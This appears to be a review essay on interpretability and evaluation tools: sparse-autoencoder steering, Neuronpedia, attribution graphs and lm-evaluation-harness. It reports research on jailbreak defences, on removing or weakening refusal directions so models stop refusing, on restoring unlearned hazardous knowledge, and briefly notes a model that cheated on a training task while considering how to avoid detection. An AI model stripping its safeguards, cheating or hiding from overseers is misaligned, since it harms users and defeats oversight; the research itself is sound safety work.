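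To test whether a latent is useful, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," greatly strengthen the latent, and check whether the words associated with it become more likely. In a sample of 6,800 latents, those in early layers mostly detected words, while those in later layers were better at making the model produce them.

The scores below are for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and higher is better.

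| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Direction learned from labelled examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

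Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but better selection accounts for only part of it, and something else in their set-up must explain the rest. Their SAE score was already well above AxBench's before they removed any latents, and selection then multiplied it by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The last row also averages only the latents that passed the test, whereas AxBench's scores cover its whole list of concepts. The table shows that selection helps, but it can't establish that SAEs now match methods that learn from labels. Asking the model for the concept was still about twice as effective.

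Later studies looked for better ways to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it. SAEs can split one concept among several similar latents, so adding latents similar to the chosen one may help. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the arrangement of directions in the dictionary partly predicts how hard a researcher must push a latent to get an effect. The rank correlation was at most about 0.55 in absolute value, and it weakened in deep layers. Such predictions could reduce trial and error, but researchers would still have to test the latents they chose.

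Some latents may have no single effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Few latents changed them in a consistent way. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly organised effects. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the text had scattered effects, probably because the right output depends on which word the model is copying. The SAEs came from a benchmark suite, not from Gemma Scope, so the proportions may differ there. A clear label, or even proof that a latent matters, does not guarantee that the latent can be used to control the model.

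### Two tests of control over refusal

The most favourable safety result comes from Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) at Apple and ETH Zurich, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They used published SAEs for two Gemma models, a Llama model and a Qwen model. For each harmful request, they compared the latents on its words with and without a jailbreak prompt around it, and kept the latents that changed consistently across many examples. While the model was answering, they shifted those latents back towards their normal values.

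They trained the defence on five kinds of jailbreak and tested it on others as well. Their closest comparison was a standard steering method that adds the difference between two average activations at the same layer. The SAE defence balanced safety and usefulness better on all four models. It also preserved knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. One defence that retrains the model reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but it used about twice as much training data, and developers could not adjust its strength afterwards.

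Assogba and colleagues also noticed that the finished defence doesn't need the SAE. Let Δ be the average shift of each latent, m a list with 1 for each chosen latent and 0 for the rest, and α the strength. The researchers add the SAE's approximation error back in, so everything cancels except a fixed vector:

x′ = x + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A developer can calculate the added vector once and then discard the SAE. The standard method also adds a fixed vector at that layer, so the difference in results comes from the choice of vector.

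Luo and colleagues did almost the opposite, weakening refusal to see whether SAE latents control it more precisely than a single dense direction calculated from ordinary activations. On Gemma 2 9B, the dense direction had more effect than the SAE when both were applied at the same single layer. The SAE had at first seemed to have more effect for the same total change to the activations, but in that comparison the dense direction was applied at every layer, which spread the change thinly.

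On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the SAE had a large advantage over the dense direction applied to every layer. The team did not repeat the same-layer test on those models, so these results can't show that the SAE advantage returns with a different or larger model. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the SAE intervention severely damaged reasoning and produced many answers that one automatic judge classified as harmful but a second did not.

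Assogba and colleagues used the same layer for both methods, so Luo and colleagues' main criticism doesn't apply to them. The two studies also chose latents differently. Luo and colleagues ranked latents by how closely they matched the dense refusal direction, so that both methods had the same target. This tests whether latents are a better way to make a change the researcher has already chosen, and on Gemma 2 9B they weren't. Assogba and colleagues used the SAE to help choose the change, and it helped. The results are therefore compatible, although Luo and colleagues also found that dense steering preserved a model's abilities better when the aim was to add refusals.

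### Partly random SAEs can score well

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how closely it approximates activations and how easily people or language models can label its latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores mean that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, then trained others with some of their weights held at or near random values.

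| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels at predicting when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who finds a latent that seems to represent deception should therefore check how well the best latent from a partly random dictionary would match the same concept.

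The name "partly random" makes the result sound worse for SAEs than it is. In the version closest to ordinary SAEs, the directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 still has a learned component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Learning the directions clearly helped, since when the researchers fixed them completely, the score for changing one fact fell to about 0.6 and the variation explained fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues call their study a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

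They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE to recover those directions. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9% of the directions. TopK, the type used in Qwen-Scope, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common directions and missed the rare ones. That is a concern for safety research, because the most dangerous behaviour may be rare in the text used to train SAEs.

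These results don't transfer directly to the released suites. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, an eighth of the shortest Gemma Scope run. Their artificial directions also occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Researchers can't run the artificial test on Gemma Scope because nobody knows the true list of concepts in Gemma.

### Successful methods and useful failures

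A released tool can help a method succeed, or it can help outsiders show quickly that the method falls short. The best example of success among these studies is the jailbreak defence, in which Assogba and colleagues used SAEs that others had trained for interpretability to find a better intervention than the standard method did. The hallucination study may be another success, but confirming that would require a comparison with directions found without an SAE.

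Finding out that a method falls short is also valuable if it stops people from spending years on it. Arad and colleagues sampled latents from all 68 layers of two models, and Luo and colleagues compared four models using two suites. Both were small university teams, and neither had to train the SAEs first. Their criticisms are also harder to dismiss, because blaming bad results on poor training is much less plausible when an SAE comes from Google DeepMind than when outsiders train it. A loading error like the one Luo and colleagues found in SAELens could still make a working SAE appear to fail.

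Some of the criticism would have appeared without any release. Korznikov and colleagues needed to control the training, so they trained their own SAEs, at about 12 hours each on one GPU. Google DeepMind could have reached its negative result about probes using its own SAEs without publishing them. The releases probably contributed more to later work on which latents are useful and for what.

### What if individual neurons are already understandable?

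Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope on the premise that single neurons respond to many unrelated things. But in late 2026, some interpretability researchers argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable.

If they are right, the SAEs and transcoders for MLPs would lose much of their purpose, because every open-weight model already comes with its MLP neurons. Researchers could study a new model on the day of its release instead of waiting months for a suite. They would not need to store petabytes of activations, and a library could not load the wrong threshold. SAEs for the residual stream would probably keep more of their value, because the residual stream has no neurons.

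Understandable neurons would not solve the other problems. A linear probe might still be the best way to detect a concept that researchers can label, and a neuron with a clear description could still be useless for steering. Partly random SAEs also produced latents that were easy to label, so being easy to label is weak evidence that neurons are the units a model computes with. Researchers could test neurons directly by repeating the jailbreak study with neurons in place of latents. If neurons chosen in the same way protected equally well, the defence would no longer be a reason to train SAEs.

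## What did Neuronpedia add, and who uses it?

A downloaded SAE is a file of numbers, with no labels for what each latent responds to, such as idioms or unfamiliar names. To find out, a researcher has to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages that activate each latent. Neuronpedia's team does this once for a whole set of SAEs and publishes the results, so anyone can look up a latent in a browser.

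### From a numbered latent to a public page

Latent 15291 in layer 17 of Llama Scope is a typical example. Neuronpedia ran Llama 3.1 8B on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, and recorded the latent's strength on each token. The passages came from the same text collection that OpenMOSS had used to train the SAE. The latent was active on 0.012% of tokens, or about 380 tokens if the percentage refers to these passages.

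The software then picks passages to display. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer* that the usual method is to sort a latent's activations into bands from weak to strong and show random passages from each, although the strongest are usually the most informative. The page also lists the next words that the latent makes more or less likely. Latent 15291, for example, promotes "Explanation", "explain" and "understandable", among other words.

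Next, a language model reads the passages that activate the latent most strongly and writes a label. GPT-4o mini labelled this latent "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models". Each latent has its own page, and users can test it on their own text. They can also search the labels by meaning, or enter a sentence to see which latents it activates. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains how programs can fetch a latent's data by adding a few characters to its page's address.

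EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open Llama model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (2026) that Neuronpedia has over 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2. Labelling them all at the Llama price per latent would cost about $55,000.

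### How labels can mislead

The label for latent 15291 mentions machine learning, but the words the latent promotes are about explanation in general. We can't tell from the label alone whether the latent is specific to machine learning or whether the passages that activated it most strongly happened to share that topic.

Other labels describe what activates a latent but not how the latent affects the model's output. One Llama 3 latent on Neuronpedia has a label that refers to the word "published", but the latent promotes words such as "online", "Nature" and "peer", which often come soon after that word. A Gemma Scope 2 latent on Neuronpedia is labeled "documentation links and related topics", but it makes "Introduction" and "Installation" more likely and "documentation" less likely. Someone who strengthened it to make the model write "documentation" could get the opposite result. Arad and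 colleagues' latent for the word "primary" caused the same kind of confusion.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) traced this problem to the input given to the labelling model. The older method focused on the token where a latent activated most strongly. It labelled one Gemma Scope latent "citation numbers", although the next token was always "8". A newer method also lists the tokens that come next, and produced the label "say 8". Lin warned that the newer method might miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts, though the team had not yet found an example.

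Labels can also change after someone has cited them. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced new labels for parts of the first Gemma Scope in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. In Gemma 2 2B, the new labels covered every second layer from 16 to 24. This included layer 18 but not layer 19, so some of the differences between the labels in those two layers may come from the labelling method.

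Some labels have a score of up to 100, but many have none, including those of the two Llama latents above. In the OpenAI method that the site first used, a language model is given only the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activity, so a high score doesn't show that the label describes the latent's effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, 2025) proposed a score that tests this by changing the latent, and found that it could explain latents that existing methods missed.

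Before relying on a label, a researcher should read examples that activate the latent weakly as well as strongly, and try sentences that almost fit the label. For latent 15291, a sentence explaining a recipe would be a good test. If it activates the latent, the label is too narrow. To claim that a latent affects the model's behaviour, a researcher also needs to change the latent's activation and measure the result.

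The jailbreak defence in the previous section worked without labels. Assogba and colleagues chose latents with a statistical test on their activations, and often needed tens or hundreds of them for effective protection. They suggested that earlier attempts to steer with SAEs had failed partly because researchers picked only a few latents and trusted automatic descriptions too much. This is plausible, but their experiments varied the statistical method and didn't directly test latents chosen by label.

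### How an attribution graph works

A model's answer to a question depends on latents in many layers, so a single latent's page can't explain how the model reached it. An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at Anthropic. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led development of the circuit-tracer library, which Anthropic released two months later, with Neuronpedia hosting the graphs.

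The user supplies a prompt, an open-weight model and a set of transcoders covering all the model's MLPs. The library runs the model on the prompt and selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. It then calculates the direct effect of each active latent on later latents and on those tokens.

To keep the effect of one transcoder latent on another linear, the library holds attention and normalisation fixed at their values for this prompt:

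effect = f_s × (d_s · J e_t)

Here f_s is the strength of the earlier latent, d_s is its direction, e_t is the later latent's encoder weights, and J represents the fixed calculations between the two latents. For example, if f_s is 2 and the part in brackets is 0.6, the earlier latent adds 1.2 to the later one's score. If the total score is 1.5, that is 80% of it.

The graph also includes the prompt's tokens and "error nodes", which represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce. The full graph is too dense to read, so the library removes the least influential parts. The user then groups related latents by hand and names each group.

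Hanna and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of Texas latents between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas latents and strengthened California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

This is good evidence that the model works out the state before naming the capital. But the team set the California latents to ten times their original strength and multiplied the Texas latents by −4, even though a latent's strength is never normally negative. The experiment therefore shows that these latents can control the answer, but not how much they contribute at normal strengths.

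Hanna and colleagues wrote that earlier open-source work of this kind had stopped at models of 2 billion parameters. Their library handles models of up to 14 billion. Gemma 2 2B runs on a free online GPU, and Neuronpedia's version requires no programming.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the library holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Error nodes can also carry so much of the influence that the graph doesn't show the important steps.

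Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint review of the method in August 2025, with contributors from five organisations. The review describes graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Even a graph that is easy to read can miss the general method. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but graphs of the same task contained separate latents for different combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table.

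Two of the five organisations tested the method without circuit-tracer. EleutherAI wrote its own library, and Goodfire built a version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. These and other replications reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviours were often less interesting because the models were small.

Other researchers have built on the library, the graphs or the underlying method:

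- Giuseppe Birardi automated the slow step of grouping latents, and found the groups easier to interpret than those from a geometric method. The study covered prompts about US capitals. Its graphs had a replacement score of about 0.54, which means that just over half of the influence passed through latents instead of error nodes.
- Researchers at Meta trained their own transcoders for a study with circuit-tracer, and one of them helped add support for that type to the library, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.
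- Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, searched the graphs for recurring patterns of connections, a technique from biology.
- OpenMOSS extended the method to attention. Its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B show which pairs of latents made the model attend to a particular token, which the original graphs leave out.

None of these projects was mainly about safety. Anthropic had used graphs for case studies of refusal, jailbreaks and misleading explanations of reasoning, but Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that nobody had yet studied these topics systematically with circuits.

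### Who uses the site

The best evidence that Neuronpedia is used is the list of organisations that publish work on it. In November 2026, the site listed 37 releases and 43 models, up from 11 models in March 2025. Contributors included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Apollo Research and academic groups at Stanford and Fudan. Anthropic or its fellows made five of the nine featured releases, and Anthropic also helps fund the site. Google DeepMind used Neuronpedia for the public demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, so even a large company with its own engineers found a shared site worth using.

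The number of people who read these releases is harder to find. Researchers such as Chopra looked up latents on Neuronpedia, and the circuit-tracer paper links to graphs on the site, but the homepage has no count of papers, visitors or registered users. There is also little evidence about its use in courses. One student learning through ARENA, Zach Goldfine, shared with the Neuronpedia community a tool for repeating published studies.

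The operators have published a few usage figures. Lin reported almost 5,000 user-generated graphs in June 2025, about two weeks after the launch, and the August review put the total at over 7,000. Users therefore made roughly 330 graphs a day at first and about 40 a day afterwards, so many early users were probably just trying the tool. The site's updates from November 2025 and from January, April and May 2026 give no newer total.

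Lin also reported a record of 100,000 requests from programs in one day, which a single script could reach by making slightly more than one request a second. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin asked users to download the data in bulk instead of requesting latents one at a time, so at least some of the traffic probably came from such scripts.

### Beyond sparse autoencoders

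Neuronpedia began with GPT-2's neurons and turned to SAEs in 2024. It has since added several other methods, listed on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

| Date | Addition | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Attribution graphs | Anthropic fellows |
| January 2026 | Assistant axis | Anthropic fellows |
| May 2026 | Natural-language autoencoders | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 36,000 attention heads in 37 models | Anthropic |
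| July 2026 | Jacobian Lens, which shows concepts present at each token | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | 8.6 million MLP neurons | Neuronpedia |

The assistant axis is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has drifted from its usual assistant character. The demonstration lets people compare ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a version that limits this drift. Chanin and colleagues invited users to try to break the limit and said it was "not unbreakable".

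A natural-language autoencoder uses one language model to translate an activation into ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. After Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic used the method on it and found that the model had been considering how to avoid detection. The public version covers one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It can produce fluent but false translations, and Lin and Chanin asked for tests to measure its reliability.

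The new method can also label SAE latents by translating a latent's direction as if it were an activation. Lin and Chanin found that this sometimes gave reasonable labels, but they didn't know why it worked.

Neuronpedia still adds SAEs, but its coverage is uneven. When it added Qwen-Scope in May 2026, it included 3 of the 544 SAEs that Alibaba had released, each from a middle layer of a different model. Users who wanted to examine the others had to download them and work without ready-made pages.

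So far the site has outlasted the methods it hosted. Google DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority in 2025, but the same kinds of page, label and search also work for neurons and attention heads. Adding support for each new method still takes work. For an unusual OpenAI model trained on Python code, the team had to build a page that showed positive and negative activations separately, write a new labelling method and clean up the example programs.

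Natural-language autoencoders also cost more to host, because the translating model has to run for every request. Neuronpedia limits each user to 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. Old SAE pages need little more than storage, but papers that link to them depend on the site staying online. If it closed, someone else could probably restore many of the pages, because Lin published the code and data when the project became open source.

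## How did lm-evaluation-harness become a common yardstick, and did safety research benefit?

lm-evaluation-harness tests a model's outputs, whereas TransformerLens, the released autoencoders and Neuronpedia help researchers study its internals. People mostly use the harness to measure general abilities, such as school science or arithmetic. This isn't safety research, but some safety studies depend on it because researchers who make a model safer need to know whether they have also made it less capable.

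### From a question to a score

Each test in the harness is a "task", a short configuration file that specifies the dataset, how to turn each question into a prompt, the right answer and the scoring rule. According to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness converts each question into one or more requests and passes them to the model. It then cleans up the responses if necessary, scores them and averages the results.

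Biderman and colleagues built the harness around three kinds of measurement: how probable a model considers a particular answer, how probable it considers a whole document, and what text it writes before a stopping point. Multiple-choice tasks use the first kind. If an answer y consists of the tokens y₀ to yₘ₋₁ and the prompt is x, the harness adds up the log-probability of each token given everything before it:

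log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. The harness picks the option with the highest total. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method works even for a base model that can't follow instructions.

Longer answers tend to have lower totals, because each extra token adds another negative number. The harness can correct for this by dividing the total by the answer's length in bytes, which in English is roughly its number of characters. In an invented example, the question is which city is the capital of France.

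| Answer | Log-probability | Bytes | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | −2.0 | 5 | −0.40 |
| "The city of Lyon" | −4.0 | 16 | −0.25 |

The raw score picks "Paris" and the per-byte score picks "The city of Lyon", so whether the same model is marked right depends on the scoring rule. If the options were "Lyon" and "The city of Paris", the per-byte rule could do better by picking a correct answer that the raw rule had penalised for its length.

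A third rule subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. If that were −9.0 for "Paris" and −10.0 for "The city of Lyon", the question would raise the log-probability of "Paris" by 7.0 and that of "The city of Lyon" by 6.0, so "Paris" would again score higher.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. In a sample result from EleutherAI, a model scores 28.9% on it by the raw rule and 31.1% by the per-byte rule. A paper that compared its own model's per-byte score with a competitor's raw score could therefore report a two-point improvement that came entirely from the difference in scoring rules.

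### Why prompts and versions matter too

Biderman and colleagues used the harness to show how much the prompt affects scores. They tested five models on the harder part of ARC with two prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. In the letter style, the prompt also lists the options, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

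| Model | Cloze style | Letter style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B beats Falcon-7B by 10 points in one style and by 46 in the other. Biderman and colleagues believed that the Mistral and Llama developers had used the letter style for their published ARC scores without documenting it, which confused people who tried to reproduce the results.

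Scores can also change when the software does. When a model writes out its answer, the harness has to extract that answer from the text, and it has sometimes done so incorrectly. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* list a fix that raised the Orca 2 model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 0% to 42%. Another fix raised a score on English maths problems from 0% to 50%. Each task has a version number for this reason, and EleutherAI told users in an earlier set of notes to "always remember to report task versions".

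Such errors still turn up in well-known tests. The release notes for version 0.4.12, from May 2026, list a fix for a reading test whose prompt had left out the question. They also list a fix for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, because the harness had been deleting bracketed text from the answers.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023, Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The company tested the models with the harness, using spare capacity on its own computers. Users soon noticed that LLaMA, the top model at the time, had a much lower MMLU score on the leaderboard than in its developers' paper.

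The LLaMA team had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published with the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared this original code with the harness and with HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
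| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The prompts differed only in details such as a line naming the topic, so most of the gap probably came from the scoring. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM counted an answer as correct only if the model generated the right letter. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

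LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with the harness than with the other two and fell behind Falcon-40B. But the harness gave some of the weakest models higher scores, so it wasn't simply stricter.

All three programs did their arithmetic correctly, but people called each result an "MMLU score", so readers couldn't tell from the name which scores they could compare. Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had perfectly reproduced LLaMA-65B might get 48.8%, compare it with the published figure, and conclude that the training had failed. An outside contributor then changed the harness's MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard's models.

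The change didn't make companies' own figures comparable. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran MMLU on the major models with standard prompts, published every prompt and prediction, and compared the results with the developers' scores. Even this study made an exception to the standard prompts for Claude.

### What EleutherAI recommended in 2024

After three years of working on the harness, Biderman and colleagues published advice that researchers should share their exact prompts and code, and avoid copying competitors' scores from other papers unless they could verify that the same code had produced them. They also recommended publishing the models' answers, so that others could rescore them without paying to run the models.

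The harness makes some of this easier. One configuration file and a version number describe a whole test, and the results include a standard error by default. The standard error matters most for small tests. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 3.9 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is nearly 8 points either way. Developers often advertise gains smaller than that. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test, not for the effects of changing the prompt or running the model again.

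When choosing default settings, the maintainers give priority to whatever procedure language model developers agree on, even over the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues explained that these developers are hard to influence, have a lot of power in the field, and often don't let outsiders test their models. This policy makes harness scores easier to compare with published ones, but it also gives developers a large say in how their own models are tested.

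### Adoption before and after the leaderboard closed

The leaderboard gave developers a strong reason to care about harness scores. Someone who had trained a model at home could submit it and compare it with models from large companies. The leaderboard evaluated over 11,000 models in total, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

After a year, the leaderboard's tests had become too easy. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says that models were reaching baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some had probably trained on the questions or similar text. From June 2024, a second version of the leaderboard used six other tests, including GPQA and a harder form of MMLU.

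Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. In a post on the site, burtenshaw recommended several leaderboards that other groups maintained and called this more sustainable than relying on one company. One user replied that independent developers had nowhere to compare their own models with the official figures. Hugging Face's evaluation team now offers its own test software, lighteval, which competes with the harness.

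People and automated systems were still downloading the harness in large numbers more than a year later. Biderman and colleagues say that naming the harness version and tasks has become a "*de facto* reporting standard" among its users. That practice didn't depend on the leaderboard.

It is harder to tell how many companies still use the harness. The page for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) still has the same list of internal users, which is probably out of date in parts. The list includes Mosaic ML, which Databricks bought in 2023, and the page still describes the harness as the software behind the leaderboard.

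### How well it suits reasoning models and agents

The May 2026 release added support for Intel's Gaudi chips, two NVIDIA software packages and a service that connects to over 100 model providers. It also added tests of Japanese financial reasoning and tests that use texts longer than 100,000 tokens. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* describes a version 0.5 in which users can switch a task between the cloze and letter styles by adding a word to its name. That would make it much easier to check whether a result depends on the prompt.

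The harness's traditional multiple-choice method doesn't work well for reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the method measures the probability of each answer straight after the question. The harness used to let people turn on a model's thinking mode for these tasks, which failed without a warning, but version 0.4.12 blocks the combination.

People can test reasoning models by having them write out their answers. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) describe a setting that removes the reasoning before the harness extracts the answer. Testers of closed models such as Claude have to use written answers.

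The harness is even less suitable for testing agents, because none of its standard task types lets a model act and then respond to the results. For tests that involve running untrusted code, EleutherAI suggests using the harness only to collect the model's answers and scoring them separately. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a general move from prompts with worked examples to sandboxes for agents, and Inspect was built for sandboxed agent testing.

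The harness is still a good choice for evaluating base models and small open-weight models. It is also good for comparing a model before and after a change, as many safety experiments do.

### Three safety studies that used the harness

The harness includes some tests that sound like safety tests, such as ToxiGen for toxic language and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, but good scores on them may be weak evidence that a model is safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities, so a model can improve on them just by becoming more capable. Biderman and colleagues also cite research in which models that appeared less biased on benchmarks showed serious bias in realistic settings such as medicine. The harness has contributed most clearly to safety research through studies that used it to measure the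 effects of a particular change.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open-weight chat models had a direction in its activations that controlled whether it refused harmful requests. When they removed this direction from the weights, the models mostly stopped refusing.

They also had to show that they hadn't simply damaged the models, so they ran MMLU, ARC, a maths test and TruthfulQA in the harness, using the Open LLM Leaderboard's settings. Most scores stayed within the margin of error, although TruthfulQA scores fell. These results supported the more worrying conclusion that someone can remove a model's refusals while keeping most of its abilities, though the harness wasn't used to find the refusal direction itself.

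The second study, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), examined unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. The researchers wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. They used the harness to measure how much a model's scores dropped on these questions and whether its other abilities suffered. Their unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58% to 57%.

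A low score in the letter style doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to chance on ARC in that style because it couldn't follow the format. An unlearning method that only stopped a model from choosing letters could therefore look successful. Other tests have confirmed that unlearned knowledge can survive. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that further training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities that the WMDP team's method had suppressed.

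In the third study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used the WMDP biology questions to check for dangerous knowledge, and tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag to check general ability.

*Deep Ignorance* found that models could answer some WMDP questions from clues in the options, so it also used a subset without these shortcuts and a cloze version. Models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

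The harness saved all three teams from implementing several tests themselves. Biderman and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience with BBQ, a test of social bias that took researchers many hours to set up properly. But comparing one model before and after a change doesn't require a field-wide standard, since any program that scores both versions the same way would do. A common tool matters more for comparing one team's unlearning method with another's.

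*Deep Ignorance* is also weaker evidence of use outside EleutherAI than the other two studies, because its authors include Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and helped build the harness. Without the harness, the team would probably have built something similar.

The harness has also become useful for interpretability. Since version 0.4.8, it has let users steer a model during a test, including with latents from SAELens. A researcher who strengthens a refusal latent can therefore measure the drop in the model's MMLU score without writing new test code.

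### Does it help developers improve capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers should avoid work that also speeds up general capabilities. This is a serious objection to the harness as a safety investment, because developers improve models by trying many designs and keeping those that score best, and a good set of ready-made tests lets them do this faster.

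EleutherAI has welcomed this kind of use, writing in its notes for version 0.4.2 that it is happy to see the harness serve as "a standard testbench to propel new architecture design". Hugging Face defended shared test software partly by arguing that research on improving language models would suffer without it. One of the NVIDIA packages added in 2026 lets developers test a model in its training format without converting it first.

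Biderman and colleagues' experience suggests that these savings can be large. They wrote that if the letter style had been standard when they tested GPT-NeoX-20B, they might have decided their training data was "garbage" and wasted a lot of time and computing on the wrong problem.

Biderman and colleagues argue, however, that more reliable benchmarks can reduce the chance that people deploy models in unsafe or unsuitable settings. The safety studies above also needed capability tests. Li and colleagues, for example, needed MMLU to check whether removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology had also removed its general knowledge.

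Developers also had alternatives, including HELM, the original benchmark code and their own internal software. The leading companies could easily have paid engineers to write any features they used from the harness. Small developers and university groups probably gained much more from it, and they are less likely to build the most dangerous models.

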